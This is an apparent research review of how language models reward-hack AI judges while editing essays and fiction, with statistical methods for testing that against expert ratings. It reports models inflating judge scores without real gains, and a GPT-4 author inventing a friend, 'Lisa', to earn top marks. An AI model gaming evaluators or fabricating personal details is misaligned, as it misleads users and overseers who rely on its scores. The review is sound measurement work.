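Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators through Upwork at $25 an hour. All were native English speakers who had an academic background in the humanities or were teaching a humanities subject. They first scored trial essays of known quality, such as one by a professional essayist or one by a middle-school pupil. The trial would catch annotators who weren't reading carefully, but passing it is weak evidence that an annotator could tell the third draft of an essay from the fourth, because those drafts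 are much closer in quality than the trial essays.

Three randomly chosen annotators scored each essay. No annotator saw two essays from the same trajectory, which kept them from giving a draft credit for being better than the previous one, but they could still meet the same story in another trajectory. The two models produced 920 edited drafts. With the 23 originals, that made 943 essays and 2,829 ratings, or about 123 ratings per annotator, so the average annotator read about five versions of every application essay. This repetition probably made the anecdotes seem less fresh, but the essays were in random order, so it should have affected early and late drafts about equally.

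Pan and colleagues do not report how well the annotators agreed, although three ratings per essay would have been enough to calculate agreement. Readers therefore do not know how much random error the average human ratings contain.

### What happened to the scores

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. After editing began, the judge's scores rose well above the annotators' and then levelled off, while the annotators' average fell in the last round.

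Grammar and punctuation were the exception, because both the judge's and the annotators' scores kept rising. On style, depth and detail, the annotators' scores either levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds. One would expect this if the model was good at correcting errors but had little else to add. Grammar also has the clearest rules of these criteria, which leaves less room for a judge and a reader to disagree.

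The gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the annotators' depended on what each role could see:

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

The amount of context alone can't explain this, because in the settings with unequal context, one role had more information than either role had when both saw a single round. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing the same context matters more than its length. With only 23 essays per setting, though, a real gap might not reach statistical significance.

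With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the annotators' scores also rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to this kind of reward hacking. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 changed both the author and the judge.

### The judge that saw one essay at a time

The most informative part of the experiment is a control that Pan and colleagues call the offline judge. It was the same model with the same instructions, but it saw each draft without the conversation, and the author never received its scores. The annotators also scored each draft without seeing the conversation. The gap between the original judge (the online judge) and the annotators then splits into two parts:

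online judge − annotators = (online judge − offline judge) + (offline judge − annotators)

The offline judge's score minus the annotators' score gives the model's ordinary bias as a judge of these drafts, and the online judge's score minus the offline judge's gives the effect of having taken part in the conversation. Suppose a late draft gets 8.5 from the online judge, 7.2 from the offline judge and 7.0 from the annotators. The conversation then accounts for 1.3 points of the gap and ordinary bias for 0.2. In the GPT-3.5 results, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators', so most of the inflation came from the conversation. Without the offline judge, the data would have fitted a simpler explanation just as well, that GPT-3.5 rates its own polished prose higher than people do.

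The control also counts against part of Pan and colleagues' explanation. They suggest that the author and the judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so the editing moves towards essays that both misjudge. If the essays themselves led GPT-3.5 to misjudge them, the offline judge should have misjudged them too.

The online judge may instead have been rewarding the author for following its advice. That would explain why the offline judge did not give inflated scores, but not why the gap shrank when the judge saw three rounds and the author only one, since that judge could still see much of its own advice. Some feature of the shared conversation seems to matter, but the experiment doesn't show which one.

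*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) provides indirect evidence on shared blind spots. It followed two families of language models through the stages of their training and measured how predictable their stories became and how much they preferred predictable stories as judges. The stories became more predictable, but when the models were asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the predictable one grew by even one percentage point. A model's writing can therefore change without a matching change in its preferences as a judge, at least in this respect. One judge also chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time when asked which was more creative.

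The control supports scoring each draft in a new conversation. The offline judge stayed accurate, but nobody in the experiment was optimising for its scores, so this method may work less well once those scores become the target.

### Two sample trajectories

GPT-3.5 edited one essay about leading a school choral speaking team. The judge gave the original 5 for detail, with the comment that it lacked vivid sensory description. GPT-3.5's first revision kept the original's howling wind, muddy water and headache, and mostly changed the wording around them. The judge gave this revision 8 for detail, with praise for its vivid sensory descriptions.

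Two rounds later, the author returned the essay unchanged, despite instructions not to copy. The judge lowered its score for detail from 9 to 7 and its score for depth from 9 to 8. So at least some of the changes in the scores were not caused by changes in the text.

In one GPT-4 trajectory, the judge asked for more personal anecdotes in an essay about happiness. The author model invented a best friend, a successful lawyer called Lisa, and the next scores were 10 on every criterion. An applicant could not honestly submit that essay, but an annotator who saw only one draft had no way of knowing that the model had made Lisa up. Human scores can therefore rise for the same bad reason as the judge's when a rubric rewards personal detail and nobody checks the facts.

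### Whether judge and annotators had the same task

Pan and colleagues say they gave the models and the annotators the same criteria, but the tasks differed. The annotators' rubric runs from 1 to 10, while the judge's prompt uses a scale from 0 to 10. The extra point probably made little difference, since the scores in the sample trajectories are all 5 or higher. The judge's sample answers also include a score for originality, which is not one of the rubric's four criteria.

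The judge also has instructions to treat the writer as a college student and score by that standard. A reader who had college applicants or professional essayists in mind might score differently. However, the offline judge used the same prompt and its scores stayed close to the annotators' scores, so these differences are unlikely to explain the inflated scores.

A more serious concern is that the prompt states that the student will improve the essay according to the judge's feedback. Both judges receive this line, but only the online judge sees its earlier feedback, so only it can reward the student for following that feedback. The annotators were not told this. Repeating the experiment with a prompt that asks only for an independent score would show how much this wording mattered.

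### Gold models in place of people

If each rating took six minutes, the annotators' scores would have cost about $7,000. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. Paying people to label them at the same pace and rate would have cost $250,000. The proxy models they optimised against had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

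With such cheap scores, they could follow the gold score at many stages of optimisation and fit a curve to it. The curve depends on *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of texts has moved from the original model's. For picking the best of *n* responses, the gain in the gold score was:

R(d) = d × (α − β × d), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

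Here α reflects how much each step of optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks when picking from about 150 responses and disappears at about 24 million. Picking from 20 already gives 92% of the maximum. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of selecting from up to 60,000 responses. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

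The results of Gao and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may have shown less reward hacking than GPT-3.5 because it was a better judge, rather than a better author. When they made the writing model larger but kept the same proxy, the gap between the proxy and gold scores barely changed, whereas larger proxies were more robust to optimisation.

A gold model can show how a gap develops, but not that people would see the same gap. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up misses any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If the gold model overvalues long answers and the proxy learns this from its labels, longer answers will raise both scores, and the experiment will record an improvement even if people would see none. The experiment could also record a decline that people wouldn't see, because the gold model may misjudge the unusual texts that heavy optimisation produces.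 Unlike expert ratings, the gold model's labels also had no random error, since the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as the better one.

Researchers still use automated references. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on each rubric criterion as its reference. The panel members agreed with medical and science graders about as well as such graders agree with one another, but the paper calls the panel a stronger reference and "not ground truth". The panel also uses the same rubric as the judge used in training, so it can't detect qualities the rubric leaves out.

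*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checked its automated reference against the judgments of two of its authors, who divided 24 evaluation steps between them. The average absolute error was 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is fairly small, but it doesn't show whether the reference tended to score too high or too low. If the reference were about right early in training and 0.1 too high at the end, it would hide a real decline of 0.1.

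*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses an external benchmark as the reference for creative writing, and treats a falling benchmark score as a sign of reward hacking if the reward keeps rising. This can show that the two measures conflict, but someone still has to read the stories to know which one is wrong.

### Later experiments that asked people

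GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long superseded, so newer experiments that optimise writing and then ask people about it are more relevant to current systems. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used a reward model trained on experts' edits to choose among 20 edited versions of each draft. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write fiction with rubric scores as the reward. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a Llama model to write product descriptions that appealed to a simulated audience.

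| Study | People who checked the texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Nine professional writers, three per set of texts | Average rank 1.58 for the top-scoring edit, 2.09 for a random edit, 2.26 for the first draft |
| *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Three professional annotators, 500 pairs each | Trained model preferred in 70.5% of comparisons |
| *Moloch's Bargain* | Participants choosing between product descriptions | Trained model preferred in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) |

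In all three studies, people confirmed at least part of the gain, so optimising against an automated judge does not always produce worse writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' result is more convincing because they included a random edit, which separates the benefit of choosing an edit with the reward model from the benefit of editing itself. They had already discarded edits that scored below the draft, so the comparison may understate how much the reward model helped. However, the reward model was trained on data from writers in creative-writing programmes, and the nine judges were recruited through the mailing lists of such programmes, so experts with different training might have been less impressed.

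Chakrabarty and colleagues also show that small differences in the reward model's score only weakly predict which text a writer will prefer. A single writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their scores differed by half a point or less on the model's 1-to-10 scale, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer who raises the average score from 6.0 to 6.3 therefore has little reason to expect readers to notice.

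This reward model would be a poor replacement for human readers on other kinds of text. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared its scores with people's judgments of whether a text was "slop", or low-quality AI writing. The correlation was 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for texts from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset. The correlations with the number of faults people marked were 0.48 for news and 0.19 for MS MARCO. Errors in the human labels probably lowered all four correlations, but the differences between them suggest that the model's usefulness also depends on the type of text.

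In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, all three annotators chose the same text in 70.8% of comparisons. If each had voted independently with a 70.5% chance of preferring the trained model, they would have been unanimous only 38% of the time, so they were evidently responding to real differences between the stories. Participants in *Moloch's Bargain* instead chose the product description that would make them more likely to buy. A description can do that by exaggerating, so their choices are evidence about persuasion rather than quality.

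Comparing only the final text with the starting point can also miss reward hacking that begins partway through training. Suppose experts would rate a model's essays 5.0 before training, 7.5 halfway through and 6.5 at the end, while the judge's score rises throughout. The final essays would still beat the original ones, even though quality fell during the second half of training. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting ratings for every round. The newer studies used preferences or ranks, which also don't show how far the judge overstated the gain.

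### A gap without optimisation

A large disagreement between an AI judge and human readers is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. The AI judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%), while people preferred it 55.2% of the time, even though nobody had optimised the stories against that judge. The judge had agreed well with human readers in earlier work, and the paper partly attributes the judge's strong preference on these newer stories to the reasoning models' surface style.

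An experiment on reward hacking needs ratings from before and after the optimisation, or a control such as Pan and colleagues' offline judge. Otherwise, a bias the judge had from the beginning will look like a result of the optimisation.

### What simple counts can catch

Some reward hacking is obvious without expert readers. According to *Writing-Zero* (2025), reward models for creative writing tend to favour long responses and those that end with explanations or praise of their own writing. Such explanations made up 22% of the average response from a model trained against a reward model that scored single texts. They made up 10% for a model trained only on examples and 4% for the Writing-Zero model, whose reward came from comparing texts.

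Optimisation can also make texts much too short. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the prompt asked for about 300 characters, but training on a judge's preferences reduced the median length to 75. The judge had preferred the shorter text in 68% of the training pairs. A length check specified in advance caught the problem before any human evaluation, so nobody had to rate useless texts. Such checks work only for faults that somebody has thought of, and a length check would not have flagged the invented lawyer.

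### Expert writing as the reference

Li and colleagues' AI judges usually preferred a language model's version of a paper's missing section to the human original. To correct this, the researchers looked for rubrics that would make the judges rank the human text first, but they did not ask people to rate the judges' choices.

They began with a prompt that asked a language model to write a rubric for a given paper. They used the rubrics to score human-written and model-written sections, then showed another model the results and asked it to revise the prompt so that the human sections would score higher. Over seven rounds, the average score of the human sections in held-out papers rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for the model-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The early rubrics listed the paper's claims and results, which rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper.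 Later rubrics rewarded concision and the selection of relevant detail.

The reversal is weak evidence of better judgment, because the procedure was designed to produce it. Li and colleagues did not have anyone rate the human sections against the model's. They did tell the revising model to avoid superficial signs of authorship, and the new order held on papers that model had not been given. But a rubric that favoured human writing regardless of quality would produce the same order on those papers.

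Better evidence comes from comparing papers of different quality. The human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium-quality ones and 0.37 for low-quality ones. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have produced similar gaps in all three groups. If the papers were sorted well, the rubrics seem to have captured some differences in quality.

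Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, to score well on these rubrics, where 10 is the human level. The first round of training raised its score on the rubrics used in training from 8.1 to 11.0. On a second set, it scored only 7.0, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model, partly because that set was designed to target the trained model's remaining faults. Further training on both sets raised its score on the second set to 10.4. On a third set, not used in training, the final model scored 9.6, compared with 8.4 for the untrained model.

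The researchers who designed this training checked it on a small scale by judging the results themselves. In blind comparisons, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. These results suggest that the training helped, but the researchers knew what it was supposed to improve. The results also don't show how the trained model compares with human writers.

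The trained model's stories had changed in ways that may have made them easy to recognise:

| Feature | Human | Untrained model | Trained on rubrics | Trained on rubrics and surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

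Training on the rubrics doubled the average sentence length, well past the human level. When Li and colleagues added a reward for matching the human text's surface features, sentence length fell most of the way back to that level, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the difference evidently didn't matter to the AI judge. Whether it would matter to readers is unknown. The best way to find out would be to have experts who wrote none of the texts compare both versions with the human original, without knowing which is which.

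## How errors in expert ratings change a finding of reward hacking

Experiments on reward hacking test whether the experts' mean score rises as much as the AI judge's while a model optimises essays for that judge. Random error in the expert ratings can hide a real shortfall in the experts' score. Bias can also hide a shortfall, or make one appear where there is none.

### The change in the gap

The judge–expert gap on the optimised essays is a poor measure by itself, because a lenient judge will show a gap on any essays. A better quantity is the change in the gap since the unedited essays:

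change in gap = (rise in the judge's mean) − (rise in the experts' mean)

A constant difference in severity affects the scores before and after optimisation equally, so it cancels out of the change in score. Pan and colleagues remove it in one of their charts by plotting both sets of scores relative to the original essay.

The table shows four possible results when the judge's mean rises from 6 to 8 and the experts gave the unedited essays a mean of 5.

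| Experts' mean after optimisation | Change in gap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | The experts confirm the whole rise |
| 6 | +1 | The judge exaggerates a real improvement |
| 5 | +2 | The experts confirm none of the rise |
| 4 | +3 | The essays got worse |

Pan and colleagues count any significant divergence between the two scores as reward hacking, which would include the second row. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition covers only the last row. A developer might accept an exaggerated improvement but not a decline, so a study should report the change in the experts' mean as well as the change in the gap.

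The subtraction removes only a constant difference in severity. If a judge adds 1.5 points for every point the experts add, a real improvement of two points on the experts' scale will widen the gap by one. A judge that uses a narrower range than the experts will have the opposite effect. Some of the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* showed this pattern, overrating weak essays and underrating strong ones. Researchers can check for either problem before optimisation begins by comparing the judge's scores with the experts' on unedited essays of widely varying quality.

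### What 23 essays can detect

Pan and colleagues had 23 original essays in each setting and three ratings per draft, but they don't report how much the ratings varied. The calculations below therefore use an assumed variance of 1 for true differences between essays and 2 for a single rater's error. These values give a single-rater reliability of 0.33, close to the 0.31 correlation between Diederich's readers, and a typical rating error of 1.4 points.

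Averaging three ratings reduces the error variance for each draft to 2/3. Averaging over 23 essays reduces it to 0.029, and comparing two rounds doubles it to 0.058. The square root, 0.24, is the standard error of the change in the experts' mean.

This figure assumes that differences between essays cancel fully, as they would if editing changed every essay's true score by the same amount. If they don't cancel at all, the variance between essays adds to the error, and the standard error is √(2 × (1 + 2/3)/23) = 0.38. The right value is probably between these two figures, since an edited draft usually keeps much of the original's story and structure.

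A change must be about twice its standard error to be distinguishable from zero at the 95% level, which under these assumptions means a change of 0.47 to 0.75 points. If the experts' true mean fell by half a point, the study would detect the fall about 55% of the time with the smaller standard error and 26% with the larger one.

A finding of "no significant gap" is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists. If the measured change is 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.24, the 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.77, which includes both no reward hacking and a fairly serious case of it. With that standard error, only a measured change very close to zero would rule out a widening of half a point.

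Pan and colleagues found that the gap was significant when the author and judge saw the same number of rounds but not when they saw different numbers. A test of whether shared context matters has to compare the settings directly, because one change can be significant and another not even when the difference between them isn't significant. If the gap widened by 0.8 points in one setting and 0.4 in another, the larger change would be significant and the smaller one would not, but the two would differ by only 0.4. All the settings started from the same rated originals, so the originals' scores cancel in the comparison, and the standard error of the difference is again 0.24 to 0.38, too large for a difference of 0.4 to be significant.

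Rating error can also cause small changes from round to round. If the five edited drafts were equally good, their highest and lowest average ratings would still differ by about 0.4 points, even with the smaller standard error. A fall of a few tenths of a point in the last round could easily be due to this error.

Adding essays helps more than adding raters when the differences between essays don't cancel:

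| Essays | Ratings per draft | Ratings per round | Standard error if essay differences cancel | Standard error if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3 | 69 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 69 | 1 | 69 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 9 | 207 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 69 | 3 | 207 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

With one rating per draft, however, researchers can't measure how well the raters agree, so some drafts should still have two or more.

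The judge's inconsistency also adds error to the change in the gap. This error is easy to reduce because the judge can score each draft many times.

### Raters who score many essays

The standard error of 0.24 assumes that all 69 rating errors in a round are independent. They aren't if a few people did all the rating, since a strict rater lowers the score of every essay she reads.

Suppose 0.5 of the rater variance of 2 comes from differences in severity. If three raters score all the originals and three others score all the final drafts, each panel's average severity depends on only three people, and the standard error of the change rises from 0.24 to 0.61. An analyst who estimated the standard error from the spread between essays would get about 0.21, because a strict panel lowers the scores of all 23 essays by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. If the quality of the essays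 had not changed, that analyst would still report a significant change about half the time.

If the same three raters scored both rounds, their severity would cancel out and the standard error would be about 0.21. But raters may differ in how much they like edited prose. If this preference varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it adds a standard error of 0.5/√3 = 0.29 to the change, and scoring more essays would not reduce it. With 23 raters, it would add only 0.10.

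The study by Pan and colleagues was small, but they drew three raters at random for each draft from a pool of 23, so rater severity should have been nearly balanced between rounds.

### Selection without exploitation

A gap can also appear when the ratings are perfect and the optimisation has found no weakness in the judge, because choosing high-scoring drafts favours those the judge has overrated. If the judge's scores and quality are normally distributed and correlate at 0.6, a draft chosen because its score is 2 standard deviations above the mean is expected to be only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in quality, which leaves a gap of 0.8.

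Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts has this effect every time:

| Drafts to choose from | Expected judge score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The gap grows as the selection gets stricter, but quality rises too. Calling this exploitation seems misleading, because the judge is exactly as accurate on these drafts as it was before.

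Researchers can tell selection from exploitation by comparing optimised drafts with ordinary drafts that got the same judge score. If selection is the only cause, experts should rate optimised drafts that scored 8 no lower, on average, than ordinary drafts that scored 8. If they rate them lower, the optimisation has found texts that the judge overrates more than usual. Only about one ordinary draft in 44 scores at least 2 standard deviations above average, so the judge would have to score many drafts to find enough matches. The experts, who cost more, would only have to read the few with high scores.

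Where too few ordinary drafts score that high, researchers can instead predict how much the experts' scores should rise. They use ordinary drafts of the same essay to estimate a slope, which is how many points the experts' scores rise for each extra point from the judge. Random error in the expert ratings lowers the measured correlation but doesn't bias this slope. If the slope is 0.6 and optimisation raises the judge's mean by 2 points, the experts' mean should rise by 1.2 from selection alone. If it rises by only 0.3, the shortfall of 0.9 is large enough to suggest exploitation, even in a study with a standard error of 0.38.

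Having the judge score the winning drafts again shows how much of the gap came from luck. If the judge's two scores for the same draft correlate at 0.8, a draft that scored 2 the first time will score 1.6 on average the second time. That drop of 0.4 is half of the 0.8 gap and would be due to a lucky first score. The other half would be due to consistent scoring errors unrelated to quality.

Selection can't explain Pan and colleagues' result in this way, because they used each rewrite as the next draft whatever score it got. That explanation does apply to Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, which chose the best of up to 20 edits.

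### Why agreement on ordinary essays may not last

The prediction from the slope assumes that the judge's scores mean the same thing for optimised essays as for ordinary ones. This is true when the optimised essays are selected from ordinary drafts, but may not be when they are rewritten.

A judge that measures only polish might well have scores that correlate with quality at 0.6, because good arguments and polished sentences tend to go together in ordinary essays. Choosing the most polished of 20 ordinary drafts would then give a real gain in quality. But a model that polishes the sentences and leaves a weak argument alone could raise the judge's score by 2 standard deviations without improving the essay much. The correlation came from how people write, so it need not hold for essays the model has rewritten.

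High agreement also limits the gap only loosely. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that makes the correct pass/fail decision on 85% of texts can still pass 15 percentage points too many or too few. This bias can differ between sets of texts. A judge could pass 15 points too few unedited essays and 15 points too many optimised ones, which would widen the gap by 30 points while agreement stayed at 85%.

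The gap between AI judges' scores and human raters' scores can differ even between groups of ordinary essays. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, averaged the scores of six AI judges on 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' average agreed with trained raters at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would consider good enough. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for the same 860 essays did not (*p* = 0.47). The judges overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated essays about distance learning by 0.06.

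The judge–expert gap therefore differed by 0.21 points between two topics, even without any optimisation. If rewriting moves essays towards subjects or genres that a judge scores higher than experts do, the gap will widen for a similar reason.

In simulations with scores from 1 to 5, Arawjo also found that false findings were most common when quadratic weighted kappa was between about 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error lets researchers measure its bias precisely, and they then mistake the bias for a real difference.

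### Errors that experts share with the judge

If optimisation adds length or polish that the experts and the judge both overvalue, the experts' scores will rise even though the essays are no better. Researchers have found that training language models on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness.

Experts can also have a bias that the judge lacks. If they dislike prose that sounds machine-written, they may mark down an edited essay even if its argument has improved. The table shows how each bias changes the result when the judge's mean score rises by 2 points.

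| Experts' bias towards the edited essays | Real change in quality | Change in experts' mean | Change in gap | What the study seems to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +2.0 | No improvement |
| Shared taste for length, worth +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | +1.2 | A modest improvement |
| Dislike of machine-sounding prose, worth −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +2.3 | A decline |
| Both | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | The right answer, by luck |

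A shared bias narrows the measured gap and hides reward hacking, whereas an opposing bias widens the gap and exaggerates it.

The choice of starting point can remove part of an opposing bias, raters' dislike of machine-sounding prose. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, people wrote the original essays and a language model wrote all the later drafts, so comparing the last draft with the original includes any penalty for sounding machine-written. Comparing it with the first rewrite removes that penalty, provided that both rewrites sound equally machine-written. With GPT-3.5, some of the annotators' scores fell between later rounds, which a constant dislike of AI prose can't explain. A dislike that grew as the prose became more artificial could explain it, but then the annotators would arguably be responding to a real fault.

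Researchers can control for length in the same way, by comparing the optimised draft with a version of the essay that is equally long but not optimised for the judge. If experts rate both versions equally highly, the judge's guidance probably contributed little to the gain in ratings.

### Beliefs about authorship

Some of the penalty for AI text may come from what readers believe about its author. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They took 30 retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Participants saw both versions and chose the one that better matched the named style.

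The researchers randomly assigned 556 people to see no authorship labels, correct labels or reversed labels. They gave 13 AI models the same task.

| Labels | People who chose the AI version | AI models that chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The texts were identical in all three conditions, so the differences come from the labels. Switching from correct to reversed labels raised the AI version's share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among AI models. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame might have influenced the choices, but the AI models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

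We can roughly estimate how much such a label could matter in an essay study by assuming that each person chose by comparing two private ratings, each with the error variance of 2 used above. The drop from 55.3% to 47.8% then corresponds to a little under 0.4 points. An effect of that size would be hard to detect with 23 essays, but it could account for much of a small gap. The comparison is loose because these were general participants matching a style, not experts grading essays. Experienced examiners might be better at ignoring a label, or more hostile to AI writing.

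Raters who aren't told who wrote an essay can still suspect that a machine did. Researchers can ask them about this afterwards, but the answers are hard to interpret, since a rater may have suspected a machine because the essay was dull. A cleaner design is to tell randomly chosen raters that a person wrote the text and tell the others that a machine did. The difference between the two groups' scores for the same text is the effect of the belief. This design deceives some of the raters, so researchers should tell them the truth afterwards.

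### Crossed designs, anchors and fresh raters

In a crossed design, every rater scores the same number of drafts from every round, so differences in rater severity don't affect comparisons between rounds. No rater has to see two versions of the same essay. For example, 24 essays with six drafts each and three ratings per draft need 432 ratings. Eighteen raters could each read all 24 essays once, seeing four as originals, four as first rewrites, and so on. A strict rater then lowers every round's average equally, so researchers don't need to estimate her severity with a many-facet Rasch model. The design doesn't remove the effect of a rater's personal taste for edited prose, but it limits that effect because each rater supplies only 24 of the 432 ratings.

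Crossing is harder when the experiment runs for months and raters start before the later drafts exist. In that case, researchers can include the same anchor essays in every batch. If the anchors' average score falls by half a point, the raters have probably become stricter.

Anchors are more useful for warning of drift than for correcting it. With 20 anchors and three ratings of each per batch, the estimated drift has a standard error of about 0.26 under the same assumptions. Subtracting this estimate from the measured change would raise the standard error of the change from 0.24 to 0.35, so the correction is worthwhile only if the drift is fairly large.

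The judge also needs anchor essays, because a provider may update a model partway through a study. For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at the beginning, middle and end of data collection, with the temperature set to zero.

Fresh raters, who haven't read earlier drafts or the judge's feedback, are less likely to have grown tired of a story or learned what the optimisation is supposed to achieve. But they may grade more harshly or leniently than the earlier raters. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, acknowledges that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers, which would need a statistical cross-check, and that organisations lose access to particular experts over time. New raters should therefore score some of the original essays as well as the new drafts, so that the same people rate both sides of the comparison.

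### Prediction-powered inference

Expert ratings are expensive, and a long optimisation run can produce thousands of essays. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) estimates what the experts' mean would be on all of them from the judge's scores and a small random sample of expert scores. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for it statistically, instead of trying to build a better judge. The basic formula is:

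estimated experts' mean = judge's mean on the essays without expert scores + average of (expert score − judge score) on the essays with both

For example, experts might score a random 100 of 1,000 optimised essays. On those 100, the experts' mean is 6.9 and the judge's is 8.5, so the correction is −1.6. The judge's mean on the other 900 is 8.4, which gives an estimate of 8.4 − 1.6 = 6.8. This is slightly below the experts' 6.9 because, by chance, the judge's scores were slightly higher on the sampled essays than on the rest.

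If the judge is poor, the basic formula can give a less precise estimate than the expert scores alone. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less influence the less closely its scores track the experts'. If the standard deviation is 1.5 for the experts' scores and 1 for the judge's, and the two correlate at 0.6, PPI++ applies 81% of the adjustment and estimates 6.82. The standard error is 0.123, compared with 0.150 for the 100 expert scores alone.

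Arawjo gives a formula for what this improvement is worth, where *n* is the number of essays with expert scores, *N* is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts':

effective number of expert scores = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the example, this is 100/(1 − 0.36 × 0.9) = 148, so the judge's scores are worth 48 more essays with expert scores.

However many essays an AI judge scores, its scores can add only limited precision to an estimate based on expert scores. Dorner and colleagues prove, for pass/fail scores, that no unbiased method can use judge scores to increase the effective number of expert scores by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between judge and expert scores. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is 1.56. If the same limit applies at the correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 in *LLM Judges as Raters*, adding judge scores to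 100 expert scores would give at most the precision of 128 to 146 expert scores.

Random error in the expert scores lowers this limit. If a single rater's reliability is 0.33, as assumed earlier, even a judge that reproduced every true score would have a ρ² of only 0.33, so it could multiply the value of the ratings by at most 1.5.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the savings can't exceed a factor of two when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For essays, this would apply if experts passed 90% of the optimised essays and the judge agreed with them on 85%. The limit can hold despite such high agreement because a judge that passed every essay would agree with the experts 90% of the time but provide no information about which essays were bad. In the earlier applications that Dorner and colleagues review, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

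PPI can still correct a serious mistake. Arawjo simulated two versions of a writing assistant and a judge that rewarded length. The plainer version was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25 but produced shorter texts. On 60 pairs of texts, the judge's scores showed no difference between the versions (−0.08, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98). After a correction based on 15 human scores per version, the plainer version led by 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). In other random samples of 15, the correction changed the verdict only about 63% of the time. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per condition.

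In a test for reward hacking, PPI makes the estimate of the experts' mean more precise, which helps to show whether quality fell. Under the basic formula, it doesn't improve the estimate of the gap between the judge's mean and the experts' mean, because subtracting the corrected mean from the judge's mean leaves only the average difference on the essays that experts scored. PPI also can't remove the experts' biases, because it estimates the score that the experts would have given.

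The sample of expert scores must come from the optimised essays. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the basic estimate is unbiased when the texts that get human scores are chosen at random. A correction from the unedited essays doesn't meet that condition, and using it amounts to assuming that no reward hacking took place. If the judge scored the originals only 0.2 points too high on average, this correction would lower the optimised essays' mean from 8.4 to 8.2, although the experts would have given them about 6.8.

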